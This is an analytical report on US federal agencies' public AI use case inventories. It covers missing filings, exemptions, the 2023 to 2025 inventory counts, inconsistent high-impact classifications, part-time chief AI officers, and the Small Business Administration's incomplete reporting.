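Outsiders can learn from an inventory entry that a system exists, and most other checks depend on knowing that. A traveler who read in an inventory that border officers match faces by computer could look up the privacy assessment, request records or write to a member of Congress. A congressional committee could ask what the system costs and how often it fails, and an auditor could compare the entry with contracts and test results. In FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies’ AI use case disclosures*, EPIC's Ben Winters argued that naming the vendor or contract would also make the lists a "fiscal accountability tool". The 2024 inventory added links to contracts, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*.

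None of these checks works for a system that is missing from the list. A gap may mean that the agency uses no AI, that its use is exempt or that it neglected the inventory, so an outsider doesn't know whether to drop the matter, dispute the exemption or press the agency to search properly.

Exemptions are also hard to dispute. EPIC lawyer John Davisson pointed out in FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases* that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves, and that "the public can't easily test those withholdings like they can under the FOIA", the Freedom of Information Act. When an agency refuses a request under that act, the requester can appeal and then sue, and the agency has to justify its refusal in court. When an agency leaves a use off its inventory, there is no refusal to appeal, and the 2020 order gives nobody a right to sue. Freedom of information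 requests can't easily replace the inventories either, because a requester has to know roughly what to ask for.

Lawrence and colleagues warn that publishing an inventory is only a proxy for whether an agency is prepared to use AI responsibly. If agencies make posting a list their goal, the number of lists no longer measures that preparedness. In an example from the same paper, the Department of Energy published its plan for regulating AI under the 2019 order but wrote "None" in every section.

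### Doubts about registers

Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, question whether public registers govern much. They were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the AI registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in September 2020. The two registers had eight entries between them, for uses such as chatbots, parking control and sorting complaints, and none for welfare or policing. Listing was voluntary, and Amsterdam's register covered only the city's own systems, so it omitted police trials of facial recognition in the same public spaces. Amsterdam removed two entries while Cath and Jansen were writing, and they could not find out why. One was for a system that analyzed how people walk to monitor social distancing.

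Cath and Jansen also argue that a register of harmless uses makes government AI look like an ordinary utility and distracts from the question of whether a government should automate a task at all. They call this "ethics theater". Their main evidence comes from the Netherlands, where automated systems at the tax office led to false fraud accusations against thousands of families on benefits. In a separate case, campaigners had to go to court to stop a secretive fraud detection system, and Cath and Jansen doubt that such a system would ever have appeared in a register.

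The criticism of what registers omit now applies less well to the federal inventories, because listing is compulsory and many entries concern policing and benefits. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the Justice Department's 2025 entries support law enforcement. But the criticism that registers leave out the question of whether to use AI at all still applies. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain that most descriptions are a single sentence and that the public generally has no say. They prefer Canada's directive, which requires an impact assessment and consultation with certain stakeholders from the start of a project, and a 2016 French law that gives people the right to be told about automated decisions and to appeal to a human.

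Lawrence, Cui and Ho accept part of this. They cite Cath and Jansen, describe the inventories as "relatively limited as implemented", and note that the order does not seem to require the detailed documentation of data and models that some registers include. Cath and Jansen call registers "a laudable first step", so the two sides disagree mainly about how much a good register could achieve.

### Clearer rules

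The Stanford team made three recommendations:

- Central rules should specify which agencies and sub-agencies must file, which AI they must list, and what it means when an agency files nothing.
- Congress should pay for more technical expertise if a lack of capacity is the problem.
- Senior officials in the White House and the agencies should use the requirements for planning instead of treating them as boxes to tick.

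The government has made the most progress on the rules. In August 2023 an OMB spokesperson told FedScoop that an agency without AI must post a statement saying so, and that 2023 was the first year small agencies had to take part. This further weakens the highest Stanford figures, because most of the parent agencies without an inventory were small. The order makes no exception for small agencies, but the White House had apparently not yet enforced it on them.

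In March 2024, OMB's memorandum M-24-10 added rules for managing AI risks. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* required agencies to report how they managed those risks and to answer extra questions about uses that affected people's rights or safety. In April 2025, the new administration's memorandum M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. It kept the inventories and merged the rights and safety categories into one, high-impact AI.

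OMB's instructions for the 2025 inventories resolve much of what the 2020 order left unclear. They exempt only the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and they use a statutory definition of "agency" that includes independent regulators. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, has lists for 2024 and 2025. An agency without AI must notify OMB and post a notice on its website. Each agency publishes one file, with a column for the bureau responsible for each use. The parent agency is therefore clearly responsible for reporting, but when a bureau is missing from the file, readers still can't tell whether it had no AI or failed to answer.

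The instructions also narrow the exemptions. Agencies must list research meant to produce an application for their own use, or that already influences decisions about individuals. They can report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents and generating code, as a group unless a use is high-impact. This partly addresses the Stanford team's objection that an agency might rely on a chatbot for something important. When in doubt, agencies should "err on the side of inclusion".

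Agencies may still withhold entries from the public on grounds such as those in the Freedom of Information Act, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. These limits are better than the order's, but the instructions give outsiders no way to appeal, so most of Davisson's objection still applies.

### More filings and longer lists

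By July 2023, Lawrence and colleagues knew of eight agencies that had posted an inventory or an explanation since the white paper. Three, the departments of Housing and Urban Development, the Interior and Transportation, had already posted something before the 2022 count. The other five were the departments of Education and the Treasury, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Small Business Administration (SBA). These five appear to be the only CFO Act agencies covered by the order that had posted nothing in 2022, so all the largest agencies had by then responded in some form.

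Smaller agencies were slower. In August 2023 the Selective Service System was still preparing its first list, according to FedScoop. The Federal Housing Finance Agency had uploaded a list to the government's internal portal but had not published it. The National Archives, one of the 11 agencies with known AI but no inventory in the Stanford count, did not announce that it would publish its list until reporters asked.

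Later that year the White House released its first combined list, with more than 700 uses of AI. FedScoop reported that AI.gov showed inventories from 27 agencies at the time, while the Stanford team thought the requirement covered more than 70 parent agencies. Some of the others may have had no AI. The combined list also left out vendors' names, which some agencies had included in their own inventories.

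The table shows the combined inventories since then. The numbers of uses and data fields come from *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which took them from OMB's repository. The agency counts for 2023 and 2025 come from Brookings, and the 2024 count comes from FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

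| Inventory year | Uses listed | Agencies listing uses | Data fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 41 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | 36 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 agencies made submissions for 2025. The additional 15 may have filed only a list of commercial products or a notice that they had no AI. The article also reports that the number of use cases grew 105 percent from 2024, but it calculates this from an early 2024 total of 1,757, which OMB published before several late agencies had filed. The number grew 69 percent from the final 2024 total.

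Part of the increase in disclosed AI uses from 2024 to 2025 reflects changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase. A NASA spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it was now including research projects it had previously left out. NASA had submitted 390 entries to OMB for fiscal 2022, so the drop to 18 and the later rise largely reflect changes in what it decided to report.

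A list can therefore grow because reporting has improved, even if agencies use no more AI than before. Large gaps may also remain, since nobody knows how many uses agencies should have listed. The number of agencies listing uses did not change between 2024 and 2025, even though Brookings found nine agencies reporting for the first time. If the two counts are comparable, at least nine other agencies stopped listing uses. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

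### Late lists and broken trails

Agencies originally had to publish their 2025 inventories by 2 December 2025. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB set new deadlines of 22 December for submission and 28 January 2026 for publication. Some agencies missed the new deadlines. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* gives 10 February as the date of its first release, and the SBA published its list on 12 March. OMB published its combined inventory in April. AI.gov no longer collects the agencies' lists, so people have to find OMB's page on the code-sharing site GitHub or search agency by agency.

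It's also hard to follow a system from one year to the next. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition image analysis software was in the 2023 inventory but not the 2024 one. A reader comparing the two lists can't tell whether the FBI stopped using the software or just stopped listing it.

Permanent identification numbers would help track AI uses from year to year, but Das and colleagues found that OMB's 2024 file had none and that 704 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. OMB's instructions let agencies delete the numbers from their public lists. The researchers had to match entries by name and description. They linked 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025, which left about 800 of the 2024 entries unmatched. Agencies may have ended those uses, or only renamed, merged or split them.

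### Who decides what is high-impact

Agencies have to answer questions about testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals only for deployed uses that they classify as high-impact, so the public learns less about other uses. A use generally qualifies as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

Das and colleagues traced 272 uses that agencies had classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025, agencies no longer treated 44 of them, or 16 percent, as high-impact, and most gave no reason or a stock sentence. Brookings matched the lists differently and found a similar share, 32 of 207. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

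Some of these changes may be correct, but agencies apply the test inconsistently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used this reasoning to classify uses as not high-impact, but Customs and Border Protection labeled uses high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the sole basis for a decision.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the result. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still not be covered by the safeguards. That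 objection seems right. It is also hard for an outsider to check whether a reviewer really reached an independent judgment, especially if the agency doesn't have to answer the extra questions.

Agencies often leave those questions unanswered anyway. According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five high-impact uses. They also compared agencies' answers, for the same uses, to four questions that were required in both 2024 and 2025. One agency supplied 89 percent of the answers that were new in 2025, and another accounted for 84 percent of those that disappeared. An apparent improvement across the government can therefore reflect a change in one agency's reporting.

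### Officials, plans and money

RegLab studied agency leadership on AI again in January 2025, with a team that included Ho but not Lawrence or Cui. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) checked whether agencies had appointed the chief AI officers and published the compliance plans that M-24-10 required. They found that 30 of 35 large agencies, or 86 percent, had published a plan or a written statement that they did not use AI. Only 12 percent of agencies had published the plans required by the 2019 order.

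This is an improvement, though the two percentages cover different groups of agencies. Wang and colleagues did not recount the inventories, so comparing the 86 percent with the Stanford team's 47 to 78 percent doesn't show how many missing inventories had appeared. A plan also doesn't guarantee a thorough search. Das and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

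The new chief AI officers were often part-time. Of the 80 that Wang and colleagues could identify, 89 percent already had another major job, such as chief information officer. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets. The rest requested an average of $270,000 to run the officer's work, excluding the Defense Department's much larger request. In their own plans, agencies commonly listed limited resources and expertise as barriers.

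Hiring has since slowed. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings requiring AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time posts from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Congress and the White House have therefore done less about the Stanford team's recommendation on resources than about its request for clearer rules.

### The Small Business Administration

In 2023 the SBA declared that it had no AI uses. GAO's May 2026 report, *AI in Small Business Contracting*, found that the agency had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Officials explained that they had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer, a limit that readers could not have known about from the declaration.

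The agency then created a form to collect AI uses from all its offices and compiled an internal list of 21 for 2024. It promised on its website to publish an inventory that December, but did not. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB, because nobody had documented the decisions and the responsible staff had left. This is better evidence for the capacity explanation than anything in the 2022 count, though it concerns only one agency. Its March 2026 inventory, which GAO considers the SBA's first, listed seven uses, all in early development.

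The SBA's inspector general published a further review on 28 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general found that the agency had no complete AI strategy and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met. The inventory also omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, the inspector general found.

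The omission may be excusable, since FedScoop links the project to a contract that the SBA signed with Palantir in January 2026, which may have been too late for the 2025 list. The dispute about the project's risks is more serious. The inspector general considered the project high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

The inspector general made six recommendations, including that the SBA collect information on AI uses from every office, update its inventory at least once a year and improve how it identifies high-impact uses. The SBA accepted all six, and the inspector general will close them when the SBA provides evidence that it has carried them out.
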